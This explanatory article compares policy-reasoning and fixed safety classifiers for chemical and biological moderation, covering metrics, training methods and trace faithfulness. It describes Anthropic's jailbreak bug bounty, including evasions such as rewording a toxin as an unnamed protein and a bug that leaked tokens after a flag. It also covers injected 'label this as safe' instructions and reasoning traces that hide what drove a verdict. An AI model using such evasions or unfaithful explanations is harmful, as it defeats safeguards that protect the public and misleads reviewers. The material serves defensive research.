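# Classifiers that reason from written policies in chemical and biological content moderation

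## What are these classifiers, and what do they decide?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. It runs separately from the model that talks to the user. Companies that operate chatbots use these classifiers to catch requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. Older classifiers learned what to catch from thousands of labelled examples. A newer kind receives a written policy with each piece of text and reasons from the policy to decide whether the text is allowed. The best-known publicly downloadable classifier of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025.

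The older kind is a fixed classifier, which learns its decision boundary in training. Developers can change that boundary only by retraining the classifier or setting a new threshold. The newer kind, a policy-reasoning classifier, ​works in chemistry and biology from a hazard policy, the developer's written rules on which content is prohibited, restricted or allowed.

### One question, two classifiers

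Suppose a student types "How do companies make vaccines?" into a chatbot.

A fixed classifier receives only those five words. It returns a score, say 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, for how strongly the text resembles the hazardous examples in its training data. The operator has chosen a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and anything below it passes, so the student gets an answer.

A policy-reasoning classifier receives the same five words plus the hazard policy. A toy policy might read: "Flag requests for practical help with growing, modifying or spreading a dangerous pathogen. Allow general explanations of biology and medicine." The classifier first writes a reasoning trace (also called its chain of thought), then gives its verdict. In the trace, it might note that the question names no pathogen and asks for no laboratory procedure, so the second sentence of the policy applies. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*,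 by OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, tells developers to put the policy in the system message, the slot for standing instructions, and the text to classify in the user message. The policy also specifies the form of the verdict, which can be a 0 or 1, or a short record in JSON, a text format that other software can read. For the student's question, the record would be `{"violation": 0, "policy_category": null}`. The developer can also ask for the number of the rule that applied and a sentence or two of justification.

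The documentation of Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, has a working example of the same exchange on a different subject. Its policy covers requests for credentials and secret keys. The classifier labels a message asking for an API key as a violation in the category "secrets", and a few lines of ordinary code then block the message. The classifier only supplies the label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that developers decide how, if at all, to use it.

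Because the policy is supplied with each item, the same model can enforce unrelated policies. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system in which the smaller of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models checks each prompt against a company's data-protection policy before a coding agent receives it. Neither example involves chemistry or biology, but a model applying a hazard policy would receive the policy and the text in the same way.

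Fixed classifiers and policy-reasoning classifiers differ mainly in where the rule is stored. To build a fixed classifier, people label examples according to a policy, and training has to recover that policy from what the flagged examples have in common. The classifier never receives the policy itself, and its rule exists only in its weights, where nobody can read it. A policy-reasoning classifier receives the rule as text on every call. It still depends heavily on training, since it must already know what a pathogen is and how to apply rules to cases, but it doesn't need training on that particular rule.

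Terminology varies across the literature. *LPG* (2026) calls safety classifiers "guardrail models" and uses "policy-aware" for those that accept written rules when they judge content. Company documents refer to monitors and filters. ROOST and OpenAI use "prebaked" for models with a built-in definition of unsafe content, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Policy reasoning is not limited to one product. *RSafe* (2025) presents a classifier that reasons within whatever safety categories the user specifies and was trained to write out that reasoning before giving a judgment.

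### Where classifiers sit around a chatbot

A classifier can check the user's message, any traffic between the model and tools such as a web browser, and the chatbot's answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that scans all three. Tool calls are worth checking separately because a harmless-looking request can lead an agent to a page full of hazardous detail.

That system is a cascade, in which a fast classifier that takes little compute screens everything and passes selected items to a slower one. The student's vaccine question would go through it roughly as follows. The fast classifier checks only whether the text concerns biology. Text about something else, such as French verbs, would go no further, but the vaccine text goes to a second model, which reasons about where the content falls in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. A general account of vaccine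 manufacture is permitted, so the student sees it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers, with a second tier "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", but the first tier now looks for chemical and cybersecurity content as well as biological. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also introduced activation classifiers, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals while the model generates text. When the signals suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system ends generation if the check confirms the harm and resumes sending text if it doesn't.

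A product can use both fixed and policy-reasoning classifiers. A company may well use a fixed classifier to choose which text a policy-reasoning classifier examines, so comparing the two kinds partly means comparing different jobs in the same pipeline. Classifiers can also work outside the live conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model page lists offline labelling as an intended use, alongside filtering a language model's inputs and outputs.

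These classifiers are separate from the chatbot's own refusals. When a chatbot declines to answer, the refusal comes from the same model that would have written the answer, because its developer trained it to decline. A classifier is a second model with a single task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends against using gpt-oss-safeguard as the model that users talk to. OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately to "decorrelate" them, so that a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

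The two layers can also differ in what they allow. In the GPT-5.6 design, the classifiers block some higher-risk scientific help that the chatbot's own training would allow. OpenAI's examples include troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and improving a method for modifying a toxin. The chatbot could therefore write an answer that the classifiers block before the user sees it.

Tests of the chatbot alone reveal little about its classifiers, and vice versa. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI took difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety and tested the chatbot without classifiers. It responded safely 87.9% of the time, so the classifiers would have had to catch the remaining 12.1%. OpenAI chose these biology prompts because they were hard, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed how much GPT-5.6 Sol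 could do in biology, OpenAI's biological content filters were off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Other tests measure the layers together. SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Refusals include both outright blocks and replies that avoid answering, so the refusal rate is a fair measure of what a user would encounter, but it doesn't measure the classifier's performance separately.

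### Why chemistry and biology are hard to moderate

Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use knowledge, which has legitimate uses in research or industry but can also cause harm. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now routinely used to make plastics. In biology, OpenAI notes that its category of high-risk dual-use work includes help that could contribute to vaccines and other therapies. The student's general question is easy to judge, but a request from a vaccine researcher whose virus culture keeps failing is hard, because the advice that would fix the experiment might also help someone with worse intentions, and the researcher's message may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

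A classifier decides whether the text it receives falls under a policy, not whether the person who wrote it is dangerous. Companies assess users separately. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts for patterns such as repeated attempts to get prohibited help. It also runs a trusted access programme that gives vetted users answers withheld from the public. A biologist at an approved organisation can receive detailed dual-use help, except in the most dangerous categories. It can therefore be correct to prohibit a sentence for one user and allow it for another.

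Violations are also rare, at least in the categories for which figures exist. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reran past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. That forecast did not cover chemistry or biology, but serious weapons questions are probably no more common than harassment. OpenAI had to write synthetic test cases for its biology and cybersecurity classifiers because some of the behaviour it wanted to catch had not appeared in real traffic. At a rate of 10 in 100,000, a team reading conversations at random would have to read about a million turns to find 100 violations.

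Someone then has to label the examples. Most adults can recognise a threat or an insult, but few can tell whether a paragraph about growing a virus reveals an important step. For example, OpenAI could use synthetic labels to test ChatGPT agent's fast classifier, which only separates biology from everything else. For the reasoning classifier, it had biologists label each test example by hand and check their judgments against one another.

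OpenAI lists "policy gray areas" among the remaining risks because experts don't fully agree on dual-use technologies and a policy may conflict with an expert's assessment. During testing of ChatGPT agent, 16 submissions from specialist testers scored above OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. For each one, OpenAI either fixed the system or concluded, after manual review, that its policy allowed the content.

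A fixed classifier needs labelled examples to learn from, and OpenAI names a shortage of them as one of the situations in which a classifier that reasons from a written policy is useful. But testing whether that classifier applies the policy correctly still requires cases labelled by experts.

### Counting the mistakes

A safety classifier can err by passing text that violates the policy or by flagging text that the policy permits. The usual way to count these errors is a confusion table, which compares the classifier's verdicts with the right answers. The invented numbers below describe a test on 1,000 messages, 100 of which violate a hazard policy.

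| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message violates the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Message is permitted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 36% because it divides the same 45 mistakes by the 125 flags instead of the 900 permitted items.

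F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, though they may not be equally important in this field.

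Precision and F1 depend on how common violations are in the test set. If the same classifier, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, screens a million messages of which only 100 violate the policy, it still catches 80 violations but also flags 49,995 permitted messages. Only about one flag in 626 is correct, so precision falls from 64% to 0.16% even though the classifier hasn't changed. A score from a test set with many hard cases therefore cannot simply be applied to live traffic.

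How much a false alarm matters depends on the stage at which the classifier runs. OpenAI set the threshold of ChatGPT agent's fast biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biological content and accepted lower precision in return. A mistaken flag from that classifier only triggers a second check, but one at the last stage leaves a student's question about vaccines unanswered.

Published performance figures are rarely complete. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports recall, precision and F1 but no false positive rate. For GPT-5.6, it reports its monitoring system's recall on biology and on cybersecurity but gives no separate figure for chemistry. Recall alone doesn't measure how many legitimate chemists and biologists the system blocks.

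The two kinds of classifier can be compared on accuracy in this sense, adaptability, speed and cost, and resistance to adversarial phrasing. Adaptability depends on how much work it takes to move the boundary when the policy changes. Speed and cost matter because a classifier may have to examine every message on a service. Adversarial phrasing is wording chosen to make a classifier misjudge content that its policy prohibits. Testers can measure resistance to it with the same confusion table, using deliberate attacks instead of ordinary messages. A classifier's recall on the attacks may differ from its recall on ordinary messages.

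## How does a classifier reason from a written policy to a verdict?

gpt-oss-safeguard is a convenient policy-reasoning classifier to study because anyone can download it and OpenAI has documented its inputs and outputs. It comes in two sizes, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The numbers are approximate counts, in billions, of the parameters that each model learned in training. OpenAI made both by further training gpt-oss, a pair of general-purpose reasoning models that it had already released for download. The classifiers accept only text, including whole conversations.

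### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Why is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia?" This is an ordinary question about household safety, but it concerns a toxic gas, so a crude filter might block it. To check it with gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer first writes a system message. An invented one might look like this:

```
Reasoning: medium

INSTRUCTIONS
Label the text under this policy. Return only a JSON record.

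DEFINITIONS
Practical help: quantities, steps, equipment or suppliers.

VIOLATES (1)
C1. Requests for practical help with making or releasing a toxic chemical.

SAFE (0)
C2. Safety advice, including warnings about household products.

EXAMPLES
"Write me a recipe for a poison gas." -> 1
"How should I store pool chlorine?" -> 0
```

The layout follows ROOST and OpenAI's advice to include instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. The top line sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the default is medium. At higher effort, the model can compare more sections of the policy and work through rules that interact, while low effort gives faster answers on simple cases.

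The policy goes into the system message and the user's question into the user message. The software that runs the model combines the two in OpenAI's harmony format, which marks the role of each. The roles matter because the text being classified might contain an instruction, such as "label this message as safe". OpenAI trained the models to follow the system message over the developer message (written by whoever builds the application), and the developer message over the user message. A policy in the system message should therefore override any instruction in the text, although in OpenAI's own tests the safeguard models often followed this ranking less reliably than gpt-oss. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that receive a policy with each item, instead put the policy in the developer message and the conversation in the user message, which still ranks the policy above the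 text.

gpt-oss-safeguard then writes a response in two parts, which harmony keeps in separate channels. In the reasoning channel, the model works through the policy. For the bleach question it might write that the user wants to know why a mixture is dangerous, that the message requests no quantities or steps, so C1 does not apply, and that C2 covers warnings about household products. In the output channel it writes the record that the developer asked for:

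`{"violation": 0, "policy_category": null, "rule_ids": ["C2"], "confidence": "high", "rationale": "Asks why a household mixture is dangerous; requests no method."}`

The developer's code reads the 0 and lets the chatbot answer. OpenAI supports Structured Outputs for these models, which restricts the answer to a fixed set of fields so that the code can always read it. ROOST and OpenAI advise against capping the response length, because the model must finish reasoning before it writes the record. Developers can shorten the reasoning by lowering the effort setting instead.

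The "confidence" field in this record is a word that the model writes because the developer requested it. A developer can't tune a threshold against it the way they could with a numerical score, such as the 0.03 that a fixed classifier might give the vaccine question. ROOST and OpenAI tell developers to have the model decide and then briefly justify the decision. The model therefore writes the "rationale" field after the verdict, so only the reasoning trace, which comes earlier, can influence the verdict.

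Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, gives the standard way to write this process as probabilities. If "input" means the policy and the text together, then:

P(trace, verdict | input) = P(trace | input) × P(verdict | input, trace)

A fixed classifier produces no reasoning trace and gives only P(verdict | input). The formula for a reasoning classifier allows the verdict to depend on the trace but does not specify how much, and this is the main difficulty in using traces as explanations.

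### How OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner

OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it uses to review content in areas such as biology and self-harm. OpenAI says training began with reinforcement fine-tuning on policy-labelling tasks, which rewarded the model for matching human experts' correct judgments.

OpenAI gives few details beyond that, but reinforcement fine-tuning generally works as follows. The model receives a policy and a piece of text that experts have already labelled. It writes a trace and a verdict, and a grader compares the verdict with the experts' label. If they match, the model receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make similar responses more likely. If the training policies vary enough, the model earns more reward by applying the policy it receives than by memorising one boundary.

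OpenAI says this training taught Safety Reasoner to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. But OpenAI describes a reward that depended on the judgment. A trace that reaches the right label through a bad argument would then receive the same reward as one with a good argument, and with only two possible labels, a bad argument will often reach the right one. Training of this kind therefore gives good evidence that the verdicts improved, but weaker evidence about the reasons behind them.

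OpenAI has published much less about how it trained the open models. It calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of the Safety Reasoner approach, and *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the models as gpt-oss models trained further to label content according to a supplied policy. Neither document specifies whether that training used the same reinforcement method, which policies it covered, how many labelled examples it took or who labelled them. The open models also scored below Safety Reasoner on OpenAI's internal test, so they aren't simply copies of it, and results for the reasoning classifiers inside OpenAI's own products may not hold for them.

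OpenAI says it trained the open gpt-oss-safeguard models without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. It discloses this because anyone can download the models and might misuse them, and it wanted to establish that its earlier worst-case risk estimates for gpt-oss still applied. This also matters to anyone who wants to use gpt-oss-safeguard as a biology classifier, because its knowledge of pathogens presumably comes from gpt-oss and its further training included no extra biological cases. OpenAI makes no equivalent statement about chemistry.

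### NVIDIA's approach: learning from a larger model's explanations

NVIDIA trained *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, released in November 2025, to imitate the reasoning of a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. NVIDIA started with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 4 billion parameters, and a set of labeled examples, some about content safety and some about keeping a chatbot on topic. It used Qwen3-32B to generate explanations of why each label was correct, then trained the small model on one-sentence versions of them, because shorter reasoning makes the classifier faster.

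The classifier receives a single prompt containing the policy, the user's request and the chatbot's response, and it labels the request and the response separately. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks how to shoplift and the chatbot declines. The classifier writes that the request falls under the illegal activity category and that the response is a refusal, then labels the request harmful and the response unharmful. Developers can switch off the reasoning and get only the labels. NVIDIA considers that mode very effective for its standard categories and recommends reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies.

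Nemotron's standard list has 22 categories, including illegal weapons and controlled substances, but none for chemical or biological hazards. A developer who wanted to moderate those would have to write a custom policy. NVIDIA warns that the model may perform worse on very specific custom policies and may miss kinds of harmful content that are poorly represented in its training data. A detailed hazard policy could run into both problems. NVIDIA advises developers to test the model on their own policies before using it.

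Classifiers don't seem to need many examples to learn to imitate another model's reasoning. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained classifiers on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-671B, a large reasoning model. Performance rose quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 training examples and improved little beyond 5,000. Those results came from general safety benchmarks, and classifiers may well need more examples in a domain where the difficult cases depend on laboratory detail.

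Developers increasingly treat the trace as optional. NVIDIA's later *nemotron 3.5 content safety* can write a short trace when it receives a custom policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of policies and returns a verdict on each one. In its adaptive mode, it writes a trace only for the policies it predicts will be difficult to apply. This saves time, but if the model misclassifies a hard case as easy, a reviewer has no trace to examine.

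The two training methods also differ in when the explanation is written. Qwen3-32B explained labels that people and software had already assigned, and Nemotron learned from those explanations. Safety Reasoner had to write its reasoning before the grader scored its verdict. It seems plausible that Safety Reasoner's training gives the reasoning more influence on the verdict, but neither company has published a test of this.

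### Checking a trace against the policy

ROOST and OpenAI present the reasoning channel as a way to understand and audit why the model made a decision. OpenAI is more cautious in its technical report. During training, it did not directly reward or penalise the model for what the reasoning trace contained. This avoids the risk that a model penalised for traces that look wrong will learn to write traces that look right while deciding exactly as before. However, it also means that training does nothing directly to correct errors in the trace.

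OpenAI therefore warns that traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect OpenAI's standard safety policies or the developer's policy. In the bleach example, the model might cite a ban on discussing toxic gases that appears nowhere in the system message. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens. A reviewer who has the policy can catch an invented rule by looking up each rule the model cites.

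A reviewer can also check whether the verdict follows from the trace. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied classifiers that fail this check by describing a harmful risk in their reasoning and then labelling the text safe, or by describing the text as benign and then labelling it unsafe. They found both errors in a classifier that had learned to write reasons through ordinary fine-tuning. They tested on ten public benchmarks of harmful prompts and responses and did not report separate results for chemistry or biology.

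To measure the problem, they had evaluators score each response on two things: grounding, which is how well the trace applies the policy, and entailment, which is how well the verdict follows from the trace. They combined these as:

consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

where λ sets the relative weight of the two. Items with lower consistency also had lower F1, so a mismatch between trace and verdict is a useful warning sign. Software could flag such items for human review.

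A consistent trace can still lead to a wrong verdict. Among the 3-billion-parameter versions that Wang and colleagues tested on prompts, one had an average consistency of 8.53 and an F1 of 74.09, while another had a lower consistency of 8.20 but a much higher F1 of 80.59. A model can misread a request, apply the correct rule to its misreading and reach a wrong verdict that is consistent with its trace. In chemistry or biology, a reviewer would need enough expertise to notice the misreading. The consistency scores are also uncertain, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores need broader human validation.

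### Whether the trace produced the verdict

Even if the trace cites real rules and the verdict follows from it, the model might have reached the verdict first and written the trace to fit. Na tested this with classifiers in the style of GuardReasoner, a family of models trained on reasoning traces written to support known labels.

Na had the classifier write several fresh traces for each input and took the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe, a simple kind of activation classifier, to recognise the verdict from the model's state at the end of the trace, then applied it to earlier states. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end. Na concludes that the model had effectively decided before it wrote its reasons.

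If the final verdict matches the answer the model would give without a reasoning trace on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, the trace can correct a wrong answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Na takes the 5% figure as an estimate of ε, which would leave the trace very little room to fix mistakes.

The resampling result is weak evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the reasoning trace. A classifier that reasoned carefully from the input every time would also reach the same verdict on most attempts, because the right answer doesn't change. The probe is better evidence because it detects the answer before the model writes out its argument, but later reasoning might still reverse an early leaning toward "harmful". A more direct test would be to alter a step in the trace and check whether the verdict changes.

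It's also unclear how far the result extends, because Na didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard or Nemotron, and the benchmarks covered general moderation with no separate figures for chemistry or biology. Nemotron seems more likely than gpt-oss-safeguard to share the problem, because NVIDIA also trained it on explanations of known labels. Na expects reasoning to help more where policies require several steps or combine rules. A hazard policy with dual-use exceptions could easily be such a policy, so the trace may matter more there than on Na's benchmarks.

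### What a trace can leave out

Studies of language models that choose the better of two texts and explain their choice suggest another problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. A judge that relied only on the answers would make the same choice both times.

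On factual questions, GPT-4o had a verdict shift rate (how often the choice changed with the labels) of 30%, and it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate was 71%, and it never mentioned the dates either. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B cited the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual questions, but their verdict shift rates were still 37% and 32%.

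These were older general-purpose models, and none was applying a safety policy. Each gave its reason in a short field next to its choice, which resembles gpt-oss-safeguard's rationale field more than its full trace. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern, but it uses the same measure and similar labels, so it adds little independent confirmation. Still, the result suggests that if a claimed job title or a polished academic tone swayed a chemical or biological content classifier toward "allowed", a reviewer might find only a sensible-looking argument about the policy in its explanation.

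Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also found that irrelevant labels affected judges' explanations when the judges compared text summaries. They tested a remedy in which the judge first had to write notes on each criterion, quoting passages as evidence, and could not change those notes before scoring. This made both the rankings and the explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels. A developer could try something similar with a hazard policy by requiring the classifier to quote from the message under each rule before giving a verdict, though Tapwal and colleagues did not test safety classifiers.

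An explanation can also be true but incomplete. For *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) collected explanations from 20 language models for decisions made by exact rule programs, such as those on housing eligibility and access to software. In one case, a family was refused public housing because its assets were above the limit and it already owned a suitable home. The model's explanation included only the assets. If the family relied on it and brought its assets under the limit, it would be refused again because of the home.

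When several rules applied at once, models often gave a true reason for a refusal without giving the applicant enough information to get approved. Of 17,859 explanations that fully identified at least one true reason, 37% would still have left the applicant with a refusal after acting on everything the explanation cited. When Arunkumar V let four open models reason first, the share of cases in which they gave useful explanations rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. Asking for every applicable rule also helped each open model that had room to improve. The 20 models tested included gpt-oss-20b, from which OpenAI made the smaller of its two gpt-oss-safeguard models, but they were explaining another program's decisions, not their own.

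Incomplete rule citations can mislead the people who maintain a hazard policy. Suppose a classifier blocks a legitimate chemistry question under two rules but cites only one. The policy team loosens that rule, and the classifier still blocks the question. Requiring the model to list every rule that applies, in a field like "rule_ids", makes this mistake less likely.

Companies that moderate millions of messages can't have experts read every reasoning trace, and language models that do the job instead make errors of their own. *C2-Faith* (2026) took reasoning chains that were known to be sound, replaced some steps with ones that didn't follow, and deleted others. The judge models were much better at detecting that a chain contained a bad step than at locating it. They also consistently overrated the completeness of chains with missing steps.

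A reviewer can test whether a particular rule affected the verdict without trusting the trace. Because the policy is ordinary text, the reviewer can delete the rule, run the same message again several times and see whether the verdict changes. If two rules each prohibit the message, however, deleting only one won't change the verdict, so the reviewer has to delete both to see their effect.

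## How do classifiers trained on labelled examples learn the same boundary?

Developers train a fixed classifier by having a model score a large set of labelled texts from 0 to 1. The model receives a penalty that depends on how far each score is from the label. The usual penalty is binary cross-entropy:

penalty = −log(score), if the text violates the policy

penalty = −log(1 − score), if the text is permitted

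The penalty is about 0.11 when the model gives a violating text a score of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives the text a score of 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty. After enough examples, the model also gives high scores to new texts that resemble the violating ones.

The operator chooses a threshold after training. The invented test of 1,000 messages from earlier, with 100 violations, might come out like this at three different thresholds:

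| Threshold | Violations flagged | Permitted messages flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 92% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 60% | 1% |

A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate users. Only further training can change how the classifier ranks texts. If a vaccine researcher's question scores 0.7 and a disguised weapons question scores 0.6, any threshold that catches the weapons question also blocks the researcher's.

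Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is an intermediate case. Its prompt contains the conversation to label and a list of risk categories, much like a policy. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Llama Guard learned to apply that list from examples that people had collected and annotated. The examples largely determine what each category covers. A developer can reword the list, but the model's training still affects how it applies the new wording.

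### Generating examples from a constitution

Expert-labelled examples are scarce, but a language model can write training examples instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, published such a method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless classes of content. The chemical-weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

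A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse dangerous requests, was given the constitution and wrote questions across the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removed accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled "harmful" would train the classifier to flag refusals. This process produces labelled examples without hand labelling, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the generating model handles the chemistry.

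Sharma and colleagues then augmented the data by making many versions of each example. They translated and paraphrased the texts, varied the system message, and applied known jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They also combined these changes. Each version keeps the original label, so the classifier learns that a prohibited question is still prohibited when translated into French, for example.

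For an early prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks. They left this data out when training the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the labels noisy.

When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution, including them improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. The harmless examples help by lowering the scores that the classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions. If those scores are high, the operator needs a high threshold to avoid blocking the questions, and real attacks that score below it get through. With lower scores, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

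Existing safety training can make the boundary harder to learn. Classifiers trained from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, did better than those trained from a finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's safety training conflicts with the constitution's narrower definition of harm. For example, the chatbot might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

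### Scoring an answer as the chatbot writes it

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier examines the user's side of the exchange before the chatbot answers. Its prompt places the conversation in a template that describes the task and ends with the words "The dialog was". The classifier completes the sentence by predicting whether the conversation was harmful.

The output classifier examines only the answer. Chatbots send text to users as they produce it, so a classifier that waited for the complete answer would either delay every reply or act too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a small layer that gives a score after each token (a word or part of a word). Each score estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, based on the text so far. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

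To train this classifier, they applied the penalty after every token:

loss = λ × next-token loss + Σ penalty(label, score after token k)

The sum runs over every token k in the answer. The first term maintains the model's ability to predict text, and λ sets that term's weight.

One complication is that the system can't take back a decision to stop. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.1, then 0.7, then 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The user loses the rest of the answer because of one brief spike, even though the next score would have been low. It therefore makes sense to train on the highest score so far, which makes such spikes costly. But then only the highest-scoring token affects the weights, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues blended the two approaches:

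training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

They started with ω at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

They also checked whether the system stopped answers early enough. It blocked 96.70% of 10,000 answers to chemical-weapons attacks. For each answer that the output classifier had stopped, they kept only the text up to the point where the score crossed the threshold, and another language model judged that text. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the 10,000, the user would already have received harmful information.

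Each classifier catches some of what the other misses. An answer in a secret code looks meaningless without the message that set up the code, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block attempts to set one up. The output classifier can catch a dangerous answer to a question that looked innocent.

### What the bug bounty tested

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that can be reused to defeat safeguards across many prohibited requests. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so getting one answer by luck would be of limited use.

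Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and estimates that 183 took an active part. Participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for an approach that got the prototype to answer them. A language model compared each answer with a list of the details that a helpful-only model typically gave. An answer earned credit if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only answers. Participants learned which of their answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get, and for most of the programme they could try once more.

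Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). At the half-detail standard, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. When answers had to match the helpful-only model's detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all of their reports.

Most of the best attempts didn't really beat the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, for instance by replacing a named toxin with an unnamed protein. Others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed details. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because of a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged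 the answer.

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. About 14% succeeded against Claude with only its ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

These are strong results, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. An improved version for the same range of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% and stopped even more of the replayed prompts. But bug bounty participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and none of them attacked the improved version, so it isn't known how well it would have done against people who could adapt to it.

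Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate what partial protection is worth. Each step of a weapons project succeeds with probability 0.95 if the person has fully detailed help and 0.50 if the help is half as detailed. Based on the best participant, they assume full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest:

chance of success per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The classifiers reduce the chance of finishing all 50 steps by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.77)^50, or roughly 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000 times from simulation. Both numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the person gets one independent attempt at each step. Someone who notices a failure and asks again would do much better, and the researchers acknowledge that real novices can probably recover from some errors.

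### The chemical-weapons classifiers

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical pair of classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and used the classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with real users.

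The test used 5,681 automated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions, with disguises that had not appeared in the augmented training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The 86% isn't comparable to the 14% in the earlier replay, because Sharma and colleagues had removed any attack that failed even against a helpful-only model.

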